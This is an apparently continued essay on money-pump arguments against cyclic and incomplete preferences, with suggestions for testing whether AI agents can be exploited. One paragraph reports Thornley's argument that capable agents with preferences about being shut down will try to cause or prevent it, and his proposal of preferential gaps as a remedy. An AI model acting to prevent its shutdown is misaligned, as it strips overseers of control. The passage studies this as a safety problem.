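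A weakness of this argument is that backward induction requires the professor to predict what he would do at nodes he could reach only by making a mistake, and it isn't clear that he should expect to choose well there. Suppose he thinks that if he accepted the first offer, he would then irrationally refuse the other two and end with C, but that if he refused the first, he would accept the others and end with B. He prefers B to C, so he refuses. Accepting would therefore have been a mistake, and it is hard to fault him for predicting that he would behave badly after a mistake. Gustafsson concludes that the argument for paying works only if rationality requires people to trust themselves even after they have chosen irrationally, which he finds implausible. Rabinowicz is less worried about short pumps, because an agent firmly committed to backward induction could dismiss one or two slips as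 isolated.

### Paying at the first node

*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) avoids this problem by reversing the order of the offers. In its upfront pump, trading ends as soon as the professor accepts an offer. The dean first offers A− for A, which amounts to asking for $20 to make no further offers. If the professor refuses, the dean offers B for A, and if the professor refuses again, C for A.

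At the third node the professor would take C. At the second node he is therefore choosing between B and C, and he would take B. At the first node he is therefore choosing between A− and B, so he pays the $20. He could have kept A for nothing by refusing every offer, but he foresees that unless he pays now, he will give up his full professorship for the associate one.

A myopic professor gets through this tree unharmed. He refuses to hand over $20 for nothing, refuses B because he prefers A, and then accepts C. This is the reverse of the standard pump, in which the myopic professor pays and the foresighted one does not.

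A professor who looks one offer ahead refuses to pay, because he expects to turn down B and keep A. At the second node he sees that C will be offered next, and he takes B because he prefers it to C. The dean has collected no fee, so a tester who counts only payments would record this as a pass, even though the professor has ended up with a contract he likes less than the one he started with.

The upfront pump needs weaker assumptions because every choice that backward induction recommends in it ends the trading. This lets Gustafsson and Rabinowicz argue by contradiction. If it were rational to refuse to pay, the professor would reach the second offer without having made a mistake, so he would still have reason to trust himself. If it were also rational to refuse B, he would reach the third offer, still without a mistake, and take C. But he prefers B to C, so refusing B would not be rational,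 and he would take B. Refusing to pay therefore leads to B, and since he prefers A− to B, refusing to pay is not rational either. The argument assumes only that he stays rational, and trusts himself to stay rational, at nodes he can reach without making a mistake.

Game theorists had already used this kind of reasoning. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or let it continue. Ann gets 2 if she stops at once, 1 if she continues and Bob stops next, and 4 if they both continue and she stops after that. In *On the Centipede Game* (1998), Aumann proved that Ann stops at once if it is common knowledge that both players will choose rationally at the nodes they actually reach, without assuming anything about how they would play at the others. In *Grappling With the Centipede*, Rabinowicz defended backward induction for all games in which each move it recommends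 would end the game.

The loss can be large. If a difference of one cent never changes the professor's mind, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz can lengthen the tree until he pays more than a million dollars. The last offer is C for one cent, the one before it is B for two cents, the one before that is A for three cents, and so on back to the first offer, which costs $1,000,000.02. This takes about 100 million offers, but the professor only has to notice the pattern rather than consider each offer separately.

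Gustafsson accepts that paying is reasonable given the professor's preferences. He criticizes the preferences themselves, because they are the reason the professor can't count on keeping A. His criticism therefore doesn't depend on blaming the professor for paying, which one might think unfair because at the first node the professor has no way to make his future self keep A.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also discuss a pump by Tom Dougherty that does not depend on foresight. The agent starts with one unit each of A, B and C. It can swap a unit of A for one of C, a unit of C for one of B, and, for a small fee, a unit of B for one of A. It prefers to make each swap whatever it does about the other two. If it makes all three, it has paid a fee to end up with the bundle it started with. The pump works only with goods that come in units, and only if the agent's preferences for another unit don't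 depend on how many it has. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz add that an early choice might still affect how rationally the agent chooses later.

### Self-regulation

A professor with foresight might adopt a further rule to avoid paying. Gustafsson discusses one such rule, which Arif Ahmed proposed and calls self-regulation. Under this rule, the agent avoids, if possible, any option that could lead through permitted later choices to an ending it would have rejected in a direct choice among all the endings. In the upfront pump, the professor would have rejected A− in such a choice, so he refuses to pay.

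Gustafsson answers that the argument by contradiction still applies to this professor, because if the professor refuses, he can expect to end with B, and he prefers A− to B. Ahmed replies that self-regulating agents still avoid exploitation, even if backward induction shows them to be irrational. Gustafsson considers this irrelevant, because he wants to know whether cyclic preferences are irrational. But it is a good reply for a tester who wants to know whether anyone can take the agent's money.

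Gustafsson also looks for a money pump that works on self-regulating agents. John Cantwell proposed one candidate with three routes, each of which ends with the agent paying a fee for something it could have had for free by another route. But a professor who starts with A might end with C minus a fee, which he prefers to A, and the dean has had to give up contract C to get the money. So Gustafsson and Rabinowicz do not think this clearly counts as exploitation.

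Gustafsson's own version uses a lottery. Suppose the professor holds a ticket that gives him each of the three contracts with probability one-third. Before the draw, the dean asks for $20 to go away. If the professor refuses, the dean waits for the draw and then offers, for $40, to replace the contract he drew with the one he prefers to it. The dean offers C if he drew A, A if he drew B, and B if he drew C. If a $40 fee never reverses his preferences, the professor will accept.

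If he refuses to pay, he will therefore have an equal chance of each contract and be $40 poorer. Paying gives him the same chances and leaves him only $20 poorer, so he pays. Self-regulation does not forbid this, because he would have chosen the original ticket over either result, and he must end up with one of them. He has paid $20 for a ticket he could have kept for free, to avoid paying $40 later.

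### What the agent must know

The standard pump and the pump with repeated offers both begin with an offer of C for A. An agent using backward induction accepts that offer in both, but should then refuse B in the standard pump and accept it in the pump with repeated offers. It can't tell which to do unless it knows what happens after a refusal. The tester therefore has to tell the agent beforehand what the offers are, their order, which answers end the trading, and how many stages there are.

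The exploiter must also know nothing relevant that the agent doesn't. Suppose the dean knows that the university is about to abolish the assistant professorship. He gives the professor C in exchange for A, waits for the announcement, and sells A back for $20. Anyone who preferred C to A could lose money this way, even if their preferences were orderly. Gustafsson mentions a slightly different condition, from Briggs, that the exploiter should behave as the agent expects. An exploiter who follows a script that the agent has read meets both conditions if the script includes everything relevant that the exploiter knows.

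Some testers may prefer to make each offer without telling the agent in advance. If the agent accepts all three offers in the standard pump, this is still evidence of a preference cycle, but it doesn't show that the agent plans badly, since it didn't know which offers were coming. A refusal is even harder to interpret, because the agent may have no cycle, or it may have guessed that a stranger offering a string of trades is trying to exploit it. Surprise sequences are worth running because real counterparties rarely announce their plans, but they test how the agent copes with someone who knows more than it does.

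Even when the tester discloses the full tree, the agent may not understand it. To check this, the tester can ask the agent, before the first offer, where each series of answers would end. The question may prompt the agent to look further ahead than it otherwise would, so it is best to run the test both with and without it.

### When there is no last offer

Backward induction begins at the last offer, so the agent has to know that there is one. If the trading could stop at any time, the agent also needs probabilities for how long it will last, and perhaps a rule for discounting later outcomes.

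An endless series of offers causes a deeper problem. Suppose the professor has no cyclic preferences and prefers more money to less. The dean offers to add some money to contract A, then some more, and so on forever. The professor can stop whenever he likes and keep what he has received, but if he never stops, he must give it all back and pay $20. Each offer looks like an improvement, yet accepting them all leaves him with A−. These preferences are compatible with expected utility theory, so if they too lead to exploitation, money pumps cannot show what is wrong with cyclic preferences.

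Gustafsson answers that backward induction cannot require the professor to accept every offer. If it did, the professor would predict at the first offer that he would accept all the rest. Accepting would then leave him with A− and refusing would leave him with A, so he should refuse, which contradicts the assumption that he is required to accept. To show that accepting every offer is not even permissible, Gustafsson uses a more cautious form of backward induction, which forbids an option if one of its rationally permitted results is worse than every rationally permitted result of the alternative.

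The argument so far doesn't settle when the professor should stop. Gustafsson only sketches an answer, which is to act on a reason that will still seem compelling later. A plan to stop after a million offers fails this test, because the professor would see nothing special about the millionth offer when it came and would want to go on. Gustafsson suggests that the professor should simply keep A. This gives up free money, as does every other way of stopping.

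This is why Gustafsson's arguments rest only on exploitation, not on the loss of a sure gain. The distinction also matters for shorter decision trees. In *A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (2001), Rabinowicz describes an agent with a preference cycle who could get A plus a small bonus by making three trades, but who refuses the first because of what it foresees. The agent misses a sure gain, but nobody exploits it.

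Some philosophers think that perfectly rational agents can do badly when they face an endless series of choices. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, imagine that Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. She wants as much apple as possible, but God will expel her from the Garden if she takes infinitely many pieces. If she cannot bind herself to a plan and is certain that taking one piece will not affect her other choices, she does better to take each piece, whatever she does later. So she takes them all and is expelled. They compare her to an infinite series of advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece. They think she is rational and suffers because she cannot bind herself.

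Gustafsson replies that his argument does not assume that agents can bind themselves or influence their later choices. This is true, but it depends on his decision tree, in which the professor can end the series by refusing and so be sure of keeping A. Eve cannot end her series, so refusing the first piece gains her nothing if she is going to take every later piece anyway. Gustafsson's argument therefore does not help her, for much the same reason that foresight does not help the professor when the dean keeps repeating his offers.

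Arntzenius and colleagues describe a similar problem with bets. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. The first bet wins $3 if this happens on the first toss. The second loses $4 if it happens on the first toss but wins $9 if it happens on the second. The third loses $10 if it happens on the second toss but wins $21 if it happens on the third. The series continues in this way, and every bet has a positive expected value. But a gambler who takes them all loses $1 overall, whichever toss lands tails, because the bet after the winning one loses $1 more than the gambler has won.

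*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* examines the apple and related cases and concludes that money pump arguments are invalid if the proposed solutions fail. That would be a serious problem for anyone using money pumps to show that a preference is irrational. It matters much less for testing an AI agent, since the tester can set a finite number of offers and tell the agent how many there will be.

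### Choosing a tree

If an agent has complete and transitive preferences and dislikes losing $20, it never ends with A− under any of the rules in the table below. The first four rows show where an agent with the preference cycle ends up, assuming it knows the tree and trusts itself to choose well even after a mistake. The last two rows show which of the four rules the tester can exclude for such an agent. The repeated offers are the best single test for a cycle, and the standard and upfront pumps together help show how the agent chooses.

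| Choice rule | Standard pump | Repeated offers | Upfront pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic choice | A− | A− | C |
| Looking one offer ahead | A | A− | B |
| Naive choice | A, C or A− | B, C or A− | B or C |
| Backward induction | C | A− | A− |
| **Ending with A− rules out** | Looking one offer ahead; backward induction | None of the four | All but backward induction |
| **Any other ending rules out** | Myopic choice | All but naive choice | Backward induction |

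## Whether earlier choices may affect later ones

In the upfront pump, the professor pays $20 because he expects that he would give up his full professorship at the last offer. If he could count on himself to refuse that offer, he could refuse the others too and keep his contract without paying anything. But under backward induction, he compares only the two contracts still available at that point, and he prefers the assistant professorship. His original plan to keep the full professorship and his refusal of the two earlier offers don't affect this choice.

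### Remembering a choice and acting on it

Gustafsson's principle of decision-tree separability says that what is rational for an agent depends only on what it can still reach. *On Money-Pump Arguments* rejects the principle but restates it in a way that is easier to test. On this version, the rational choice at a node stays the same if the part of the tree that begins there is given to the agent as a new problem.

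The pumps depend on the agent ignoring its earlier choices. At the end of the standard pump, the professor holds the associate professorship and pays to get the full professorship back, because he prefers it even with the fee. A professor who gave weight to the past could refuse to pay because he had that contract an hour ago. The dean would then collect nothing, even though the professor's preferences among the three contracts would still be cyclic.

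Separability lets the professor use his memory to work out how much money he has left or what the dean is likely to offer next, since both affect what he can still get. He can also treat his past choices as evidence of what he will do later. But separability does not let him treat the fact that he once could have kept contract A as a reason for or against the options he has left. So an agent can remember the whole sequence and still pay to complete the loop. An agent with no record of its earlier choices cannot act on them, even if it would want to.

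Agents that respect separability need much less computation because they can use dynamic programming, which solves a decision tree from the end and settles each part separately. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, points out that an agent that gives up separability can no longer use this method. Suppose an agent makes five choices between two options, with a coin toss after each. The tree has 341 choice nodes, so dynamic programming needs 341 comparisons, but there are $2^{31}$ complete plans, more than two billion. Jaffray treats a plan as cooperation between the decision maker's successive selves, and proposes ways of keeping to it that remain computationally manageable and still prevent money pumps.

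### The pump against preferential gaps

The dispute over separability matters most for agents with preferential gaps. Let A now be a Fabergé egg, B a long-lost wedding album, and A− the egg with a dollar less in the owner's pocket. The owner's preferences are

$$A \succ A^-, \qquad A \parallel B, \qquad A^- \parallel B$$

where $\parallel$ marks a preferential gap. The owner is not indifferent between egg and album, because then losing a dollar would tip the balance. Philosophers call this the small-improvement test. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) applies it to someone who prefers neither three apples and four oranges nor one apple and seven oranges. If that person would still have no preference after a small addition to one of the bundles, they have a gap.

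No utility function can represent such preferences. *Why Not Subagents?* shows this with a diner who prefers pepperoni to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. If having no preference meant equal utility, anchovy would have the same utility as both, and pepperoni could not have higher utility than mushroom.

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested the pump, which takes two swaps. The exploiter offers the album for the egg, then offers the egg back for the album and a dollar. Neither swap goes against the owner's preferences, but an owner who makes both has paid a dollar for an egg they could have kept.

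The owner need not make both swaps, however. An owner who tosses a coin at each offer keeps the egg half the time, ends with the album a quarter of the time, and loses the dollar a quarter of the time. A tester who runs the pump once will therefore usually see no loss, but has a 94% chance of seeing at least one in ten independent runs. The exploiter also risks being left with an egg in place of its album.

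Gustafsson looks for a version that does force the loss, and begins by asking where an owner who makes both swaps goes wrong. He argues that the second swap can't be the mistake, because the owner only turned down an album that they did not prefer to what they got. The mistake must therefore be the first swap. But whether a choice is rational now cannot depend on what the agent will do later, so the first swap is a mistake even if the owner then keeps the album. From this he derives a rule of precaution that the owner should not give up the egg if the next choice will be between the album and the egg less a dollar.

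An owner who follows this rule is safe from the two-swap pump, but Gustafsson describes another pump that targets them. In it, the owner starts with the egg and knows all four offers in advance.

| Offer | If the owner accepts | If the owner refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keeps the egg, pays $1, and trading ends | Goes to offer 2 |
| 2 | Keeps the egg, pays $2, and trading ends | Goes to offer 3 |
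| 3 | Gets the album, and trading ends | Goes to offer 4 |
| 4 | Gets the album but pays $1 | Keeps the egg for free |

At offer 4 the owner might accept or refuse, since a dollar is not enough to make them prefer one option to the other. Refusing offer 3 could therefore lead to the album less a dollar, which is worse than the album, and could not lead to anything the owner prefers to the album. By the rule of precaution, the owner would accept offer 3. Offer 2 is then effectively a choice between the egg less $2 and the album, and again the owner might choose either. Refusing offer 1 could therefore leave the owner with the egg less $2 and could not lead to anything they prefer to the egg less $1, so they pay the dollar.

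### Thornley's policy

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley gives a policy that avoids these losses: never choose an option that you like less than one you previously turned down. Under this policy, an owner who has swapped the egg for the album will not then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar, because they already turned down the egg. Keeping the album does not go against their preferences, because they never preferred the egg minus a dollar to the album.

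Thornley argues that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences if the agent knows the offers in advance, uses backward induction, and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the policy ruled out Y when the only alternative was Z, which the agent likes less. The policy rules out Y only if the agent earlier turned down some X that it likes more than Y. By transitivity, the agent also likes X more than Z. Everything ahead was therefore worse than X, so an agent with foresight would not have turned X down.

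The policy also changes the four-offer pump. An owner who has refused the album at offer 3 will not take the album less a dollar at offer 4, so they keep the egg. An owner who has refused to pay $1 will not pay $2. Refusing offer 1 therefore leads to the egg or the album, and paying has no advantage over either. However, if the owner is certain that they would take the album at offer 3, offer 1 is effectively a choice between the egg less a dollar and the album. The policy, read literally, still lets them pay, because they haven't turned anything down yet.

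A rule that compares whole plans closes this loophole. Under the rule in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), the agent picks a currently acceptable plan that no other currently acceptable plan beat at an earlier point. Paying at offer 1 is never acceptable, because refusing every offer is better. The article proves that agents that combine this rule with backward induction never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain, even under uncertainty.

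An agent can achieve one half of that result without the other. John Wentworth, who writes about AI alignment, suggested that an agent with gaps in its preferences should trade only for something it strictly prefers to what it holds. This rule also protects the agent from the two-swap pump. But suppose the agent holds the egg and is offered the chance to swap it for the album, then to swap the album for the egg plus a dollar. Wentworth's agent refuses the first swap because it doesn't strictly prefer the album to the egg, so it never gets the dollar.

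One reader of Thornley's essay asked whether the policy fills in the missing preferences, since an owner who has given up the egg now acts as if they prefer the album to the egg less a dollar. Thornley agreed that this happens as the agent turns down more options, but said it might take a very long time to affect every gap in its preferences. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* argues that, when the agent knows the decision tree, no preference has changed. A mule that can't compare hay with water might pick the hay and walk towards it. Anyone watching can then predict where it will end up, even though it could just as well have picked the water.

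A tester can still find the gap by offering improvements. Thornley describes an agent that chooses A over B, then swaps A for B, and then refuses to swap B for A plus a dollar. An agent that was indifferent between A and B and wanted the dollar would have taken the last offer. The policy does not explain the refusal, because the agent has never turned down anything better than A plus a dollar.

### What is rational and what an agent will do

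Gustafsson replied in the comments under the essay in February 2023. He wrote that the policy was a form of resolute choice that he had already rejected in his book. His main objection was that the policy gives the owner no reason to act as it requires. By the time of the last offer, the owner can no longer get the egg without a fee. They can have either the album or the egg minus a dollar, and neither is worse than the other. It should not matter to them that they could once have had something better. He added that a wish to avoid money pumps cannot by itself support the policy, because an agent could also avoid them by completing its preferences.

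Thornley answered that the essay was not about what rationality requires. An argument that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will have complete preferences needs a form of separability about what such agents are disposed to do. Thornley was willing to grant that the owner has no reason to refuse the egg less a dollar, since it is enough that advanced agents might refuse it anyway. Thornley also pointed out that most people let the past affect their choices, and that artificial agents could remember their past decisions better than people do. Gustafsson replied that many people may be irrational and that his objection had nothing to do with poor memory.

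Thornley has the stronger argument about what artificial agents will do. If two kinds of agent avoid the loss, avoiding it cannot show which kind an agent is. Completing one's preferences may also be the harder way to avoid it. Another commenter noted that closing a gap in preferences carefully can take a lot of thought, while closing gaps arbitrarily can create a cycle. But Thornley's claim is only about what agents might do, and the policy's existence does not make it likely that training will produce an agent that follows it. Only evidence about actual agents could settle that.

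Thornley has a practical interest in the answer. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out Thornley's argument that agents act on their preferences about being shut down, and so will try to cause or prevent it. Backward induction is one of the argument's assumptions. To avoid this problem, Thornley proposes building agents with preferential gaps, so that they have no preference about when someone shuts them down. If gaps always led to losses, capable agents might not keep them.

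### Six forms of resolute choice

Resolute choice means keeping to an earlier plan even when present preferences favour leaving it. Gustafsson finds six versions in the literature and rejects them all as replies to money-pump arguments.

Deciding to refuse every offer might change the professor's preferences, so that he now prefers the full professorship to the assistant one and is no longer tempted by the last offer. Gustafsson counts any escape by revising preferences, including this one, as a victory for the money-pump argument. He also objects that adopting a plan in this way is an extra option that the original tree does not contain, and that anyone who adds it can also attach a penalty large enough to deter the agent from choosing it. A defender might say that an agent with a gap has never compared the egg with the album, and forms a preference when it has to choose. Gustafsson answers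 that an agent has a gap only if it would still rank neither at least as high as the other after comparing them. But if the only concern is whether the agent will lose money, an agent that revises its preferences in time is as safe as one that never had a cycle.

A plan might instead make the agent unable to do anything else. Gustafsson finds this implausible, because people who have made a plan can still depart from it. Odysseus could not steer towards the Sirens, but only because his crew had tied him to the mast, which was a further option with its own disadvantages. The idea is less strange for software, since a developer could add a check that blocks any trade in which the agent would pay a fee to get back something it had held before. Gustafsson's other point still holds, because an agent with that check can no longer accept the trade and so faces a different decision tree. The tester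 should treat the check as part of the configuration under test.

Some philosophers suggest that the agent keeps its ordinary preferences but also has a second-order preference for being steadfast. Gustafsson replies that if this second preference affects what the agent does, it belongs among the agent's overall preferences, which are what the axioms apply to. The distinction could still describe how some systems work, for example if one component ranks outcomes and another enforces commitments. But the tester sees only the choices that the two components produce together.

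Once steadfastness is part of the overall preferences, the descriptions of the outcomes have to include it. The professor then chooses between "the full professorship, having kept to my plan" and "the assistant professorship, having abandoned it". Gustafsson again objects that this means caring about a sunk cost. A defender can point out that in the upfront pump the professor only needs to refuse the first offer, before he has lost anything. Gustafsson answers that the professor already knows he would give up contract A later, so he should regard it as lost from the start. This answer is convincing only if the professor would give it up, and a resolute agent denies that he would.

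The best case for describing outcomes more finely is Machina's example of a mother who has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She prefers tossing a coin to simply picking a child, and once Abigail has won the toss, she will not give Benjamin the treat. If the result made no difference to her, she would want to toss again and again, and neither child would ever get the treat. Machina concludes that a rational agent may take into account what could have happened but didn't. Gustafsson replies that fairness makes the outcomes different, and that the mother's choice respects separability when they are described that way.

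Gustafsson's reply works, but it also helps his opponents. If a fair toss can change the outcome, a defender of resolute choice will ask why a promise to oneself cannot change it too. A tester who records only which child gets the treat will find that the mother's choice depends on what happened earlier, but not whether she cares about fairness or rejects separability.

In the boldest version of resolute choice, the agent follows its plan even though, all things considered, it prefers not to. Gustafsson thinks this is plainly irrational, since the agent's preferences already cover everything it cares about. The philosopher David Gauthier argues that a professor who keeps to his plan ends with the full professorship and all his money, which is better than the full professorship less $20, the outcome he would have had without the plan. Gustafsson replies, following Michael Bratman, that by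 the time the last offer comes, the alternative is the assistant professorship, which the professor prefers, and no longer the full professorship less $20. A defender's only remaining reply is that agents who reason like Gauthier keep their $20.

The mildest version, which Gustafsson attributes to Rabinowicz, has the agent follow its plan unless it prefers to leave it. This helps the owner of the egg but not the professor, who prefers to leave his plan. Gustafsson rejects it for the reason he gave Thornley. Suppose the owner planned to keep the egg and has reached offer 4. They passed over the plan that ends with the album less a dollar because the album itself was available. It isn't available now, so that reason no longer applies. The owner's best answer is that their preferences don't settle the choice, so something else must. A rule that never goes against their preferences and prevents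 a loss seems at least as good as tossing a coin.

### Agents that choose a whole policy in advance

*On Money-Pump Arguments* gives another argument against separability. Some decision theorists think that an agent should choose one policy covering every situation it might face, and then follow it even where another act would be better if the situation were considered alone. They call this updatelessness. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* describes it as an informal version of resolute choice, and notes that it is the easiest way to guarantee that an agent avoids sure losses, because the agent never follows a plan it would have rejected at the start.

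The usual argument for updatelessness concerns cases in which someone else predicts what the agent will do. In Derek Parfit's example, a driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert and will take the traveller to town only if the driver expects to be paid there. The driver is very good at telling who will pay. Once in town, the traveller gains nothing by paying, so a traveller who respects separability would not pay. The driver therefore leaves that traveller in the desert, but would rescue one who would pay.

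A defender of separability can reply that the driver is rewarding an irrational disposition, and that one could invent a driver who rewards any disposition. That seems a fair reply about drivers, but in the upfront pump the professor himself makes the prediction, and no outsider rewards him for his disposition. He pays because he correctly predicts that he would abandon his plan. If he were the kind of agent that keeps to a policy, he would correctly predict that and refuse to pay.

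A policy does not cure the professor's cycle. It only saves him from paying for a contract that he already had.

### Offering the same options after different histories

A tester can therefore treat separability as a hypothesis about the agent. The restatement in *On Money-Pump Arguments* suggests checking it by giving the agent the same remaining options after different histories and seeing whether its choices differ.

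In the example of the egg and the album, the agent's last choice is always whether to trade the album and a dollar for the egg. The tester varies how the agent came to hold the album.

- The agent starts with the album and has made no earlier choice.
- The agent starts with the egg and accepts a swap for the album.
- The agent starts with an unrelated object, such as a painting, and accepts a swap for the album.
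- The agent starts with the egg, and a lottery replaces it with the album.

An agent that respects separability should accept the last swap equally often in all four cases. An agent that follows Thornley's policy will always refuse it after swapping away the egg, but may accept it in the other three cases. The painting case tests whether any earlier trade has the same effect. The lottery case tests whether the effect depends on the agent having turned the egg down, or only on having once had it.

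The agent's money, and what it knows about later offers, must be the same in every case. Ideally, the swap should be the last offer, and the agent should know this. Otherwise, an agent that has just been offered the egg again at a higher price may refuse the swap because it expects more tricks. Separability allows such a refusal, since it is based on what the agent expects to happen later.

An agent with a gap may choose differently from one run to the next, so the tester needs repeated runs. If the agent accepts half the time when it starts with the album and never after swapping away the egg, twenty runs of each case will make the difference obvious, because an agent that still accepted half the time would refuse all twenty times only about once in a million. To detect a fall from 50% to 40% reliably, the tester would need nearly 400 runs of each case.

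Selection is also a problem. The runs in which the agent gives up the egg may be those in which it happens to favour the album, which would make it more likely to keep the album anyway. Comparing them with runs in which it gives up a painting for the album helps, because the agent may favour the album in those runs too. With a language model, the tester can also write the earlier swap into the context so that every run reaches the last offer, but the model may not treat a choice it did not make as its own.

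If the choices do not differ, the agent may have ignored its history or failed to register it. The tester can find out by asking the agent what it held at the start. This question should come after the last choice, because asking it earlier could prompt the agent to take its history into account. An agent that answers correctly but chose as if it had started with the album remembers its history but ignored it when choosing.

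A similar check on the professor can separate forms of resolute choice that look alike in the egg case. The professor is offered the assistant professorship in exchange for the full one, either as the only offer or as the final offer of the upfront pump, after he has refused the first two. He accepts when it is the only offer. The table shows what agents do after the longer histories, assuming that the owner planned to end with the album and the professor planned to keep his contract.

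| How the agent treats its past | Album for the egg less $1, after giving up the egg | Full for assistant professorship, after two refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Respects separability | Sometimes accepts | Accepts |
| Keeps to its plan unless it prefers to leave it | Refuses | Accepts |
| Follows Thornley's policy | Refuses | Refuses |
| Keeps to its plan whatever it prefers | Refuses | Refuses |

Thornley's policy differs here from the plan-keeping rule that Gustafsson identified it with. The policy rules out the assistant professorship because the professor has already turned down the associate one, which he prefers to it. He therefore keeps the full professorship, even though he would rather swap it for the assistant one. Thornley's proof that the policy never requires agents to act against their preferences does not apply, because it assumes transitive preferences and the professor's are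 cyclic.

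## Delay, risk and preferences that change

An exploiter can also profit from an agent that has no preference cycle at any one time, if the agent plans one thing and prefers another when the time comes. An agent is dynamically consistent if it chooses at each later node what it planned to choose there. Dynamic consistency can fail simply because a reward has come closer, or because a chance event has ruled out some outcomes.

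### Rewards that come closer

Suppose an agent gives full value to whatever it receives today and half value to anything it receives later, no matter how long the delay. On Monday it holds a note that pays 10 on Tuesday. An exploiter offers to replace this note with one that pays 15 on Wednesday, for a fee of 1. On Tuesday the exploiter offers to swap the notes back for another fee of 1.

| Day of the offer | Value of refusing | Value of accepting |
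|---|---|---|
| Monday | 10 on Tuesday, worth 5 | 15 on Wednesday less 1 now, worth 7.5 − 1 = 6.5 |
| Tuesday | 15 on Wednesday, worth 7.5 | 10 now less 1 now, worth 9 |

A naive agent accepts both offers, so it pays 2 and receives the 10 it would have had anyway. Its preferences are consistent on each day, since it gives every option a single number, but the numbers change overnight.

Impatience alone does not cause this. Suppose instead that a reward keeps a fixed fraction $d$ of its value for each day of waiting. On Monday the agent compares $10d$ with $15d^2$, and on Tuesday it compares 10 with $15d$. It prefers the larger reward on both days if $d$ is above two-thirds, and the smaller reward on both days if $d$ is below two-thirds.

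An agent with foresight knows on Monday that it would swap back on Tuesday. Accepting the first offer would therefore mean paying a fee of 1 on Monday to get 9 on Tuesday, a trade worth 3.5 to it on Monday. Keeping the original note is worth 5, so it declines. A Wednesday note that it could not exchange later would be worth 7.5 on Monday, so the agent would pay up to 2.5 to bind itself by swapping the original note for one.

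Foresight does not help if the agent starts with an ordinary Wednesday note. The exploiter can ask for 1 on Monday in return for not making Tuesday's offer. If the agent refuses, it expects to swap on Tuesday and end up with 9, which is worth 4.5 to it on Monday. Paying leaves it with something worth 6.5, so it pays, although it could have kept the note for free by refusing both offers. The professor paid in the upfront pump for the same reason.

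### Choices behind a chance event

Now take an agent that prefers a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four, so economists call this pattern the common ratio effect. It violates independence, just as the earlier choices between $1 million and a chance of $3 million did. If getting nothing has utility 0, the two preferences require

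$$u(3000) > 0.8\,u(4000) \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.2\,u(4000) > 0.25\,u(3000)$$

Multiplying the second inequality by four gives $0.8\,u(4000) > u(3000)$, which contradicts the first.

An exploiter can take money from the agent by trading tickets with it that pay only if an event with a 25% chance happens. The agent starts with a safe ticket, which pays $3,000 if the event happens. The exploiter offers to swap it for a risky ticket, which gives an 80% chance of $4,000 if the event happens. At the start, the risky ticket has a 20% chance of paying $4,000 and the safe ticket has a 25% chance of paying $3,000. The agent prefers the risky ticket at those odds, so it pays $10 to swap. If the event does not happen, both tickets are worthless and the agent has lost $10. If it does happen, the safe ticket is certain to pay $3,000, so the agent pays another $10 to swap back and ends up $20 worse off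 than if it had never traded.

An agent with foresight refuses the first swap, but Gustafsson gives a version that exploits it too. The agent starts with the risky ticket, and the exploiter asks for $10 not to offer the safe one later. The agent knows it would accept the safe ticket if the event happened, so refusing to pay amounts to taking a 25% chance of $3,000. It prefers a 20% chance of $4,000, even at a cost of $10, so it pays. It could have kept both the risky ticket and the $10 by refusing every offer.

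The economist Maurice Allais's challenge to independence requires a different pump. Many people prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. In Gustafsson's pump, the agent holds a ticket that gives it the 11% chance of $1 million if a fair coin lands heads and the three-way gamble if it lands tails. After either result, the agent would pay, say, $20 to swap what it got for the option it prefers.

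But with or without these swaps, the agent has a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing. Before the toss, it sees the later offers only as a $20 charge, so it pays $10 to prevent them.

Each of these arguments depends on an assumption about how the agent treats a choice that follows a chance event. Four versions of the $3,000 problem show what these assumptions are.

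| Version | When the agent chooses | Options |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Immediately, with no earlier event | $3,000 for sure, or an 80% chance of $4,000 |
| 2 | After the 25% event has happened | The same |
| 3 | Before the 25% event | The same, if the event happens |
| 4 | Before a single draw | A 25% chance of $3,000, or a 20% chance of $4,000 |

Separability requires the same choice in versions 1 and 2, because the earlier event no longer affects what the agent can get. Timing independence requires the same choice in versions 2 and 3, whether the agent decides after the event or commits beforehand. Reduction of compound lotteries requires the same choice in versions 3 and 4, because a 25% chance of an 80% chance is a 20% chance.

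An agent with the common ratio pattern chooses the $3,000 in version 1 and the $4,000 in version 4, so it must break at least one of these principles. The pump exploits an agent that respects separability and reduction and therefore breaks timing independence. Machina, who devised the case of the mother and her treat, argued that we should expect such agents to break separability instead. On his account, an agent that has reached the choice still evaluates each option as part of the whole tree, so it keeps the risky ticket and never pays the second fee.

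### What people do

Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, tested four principles of dynamic choice with real money, giving different decision trees to different groups. Their subjects violated timing independence, the principle that an agent caught in a money pump breaks, though the common ratio effect was fairly weak in this sample.

A later experiment tested separability alone. Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2005), in *Are bygones bygones?*, offered people £8 for sure or an 80% chance of £14. One group chose immediately. A second group first had to survive a single draw with a 25% chance of success, and a third had to survive six draws with the same overall chance. Of the 377 participants, 144 reached the choice. The share who took the gamble was 56% in the first group, 48% in the second and 52% in the third, and the differences were not significant.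 If Machina were right, more people should have gambled after surviving a draw.

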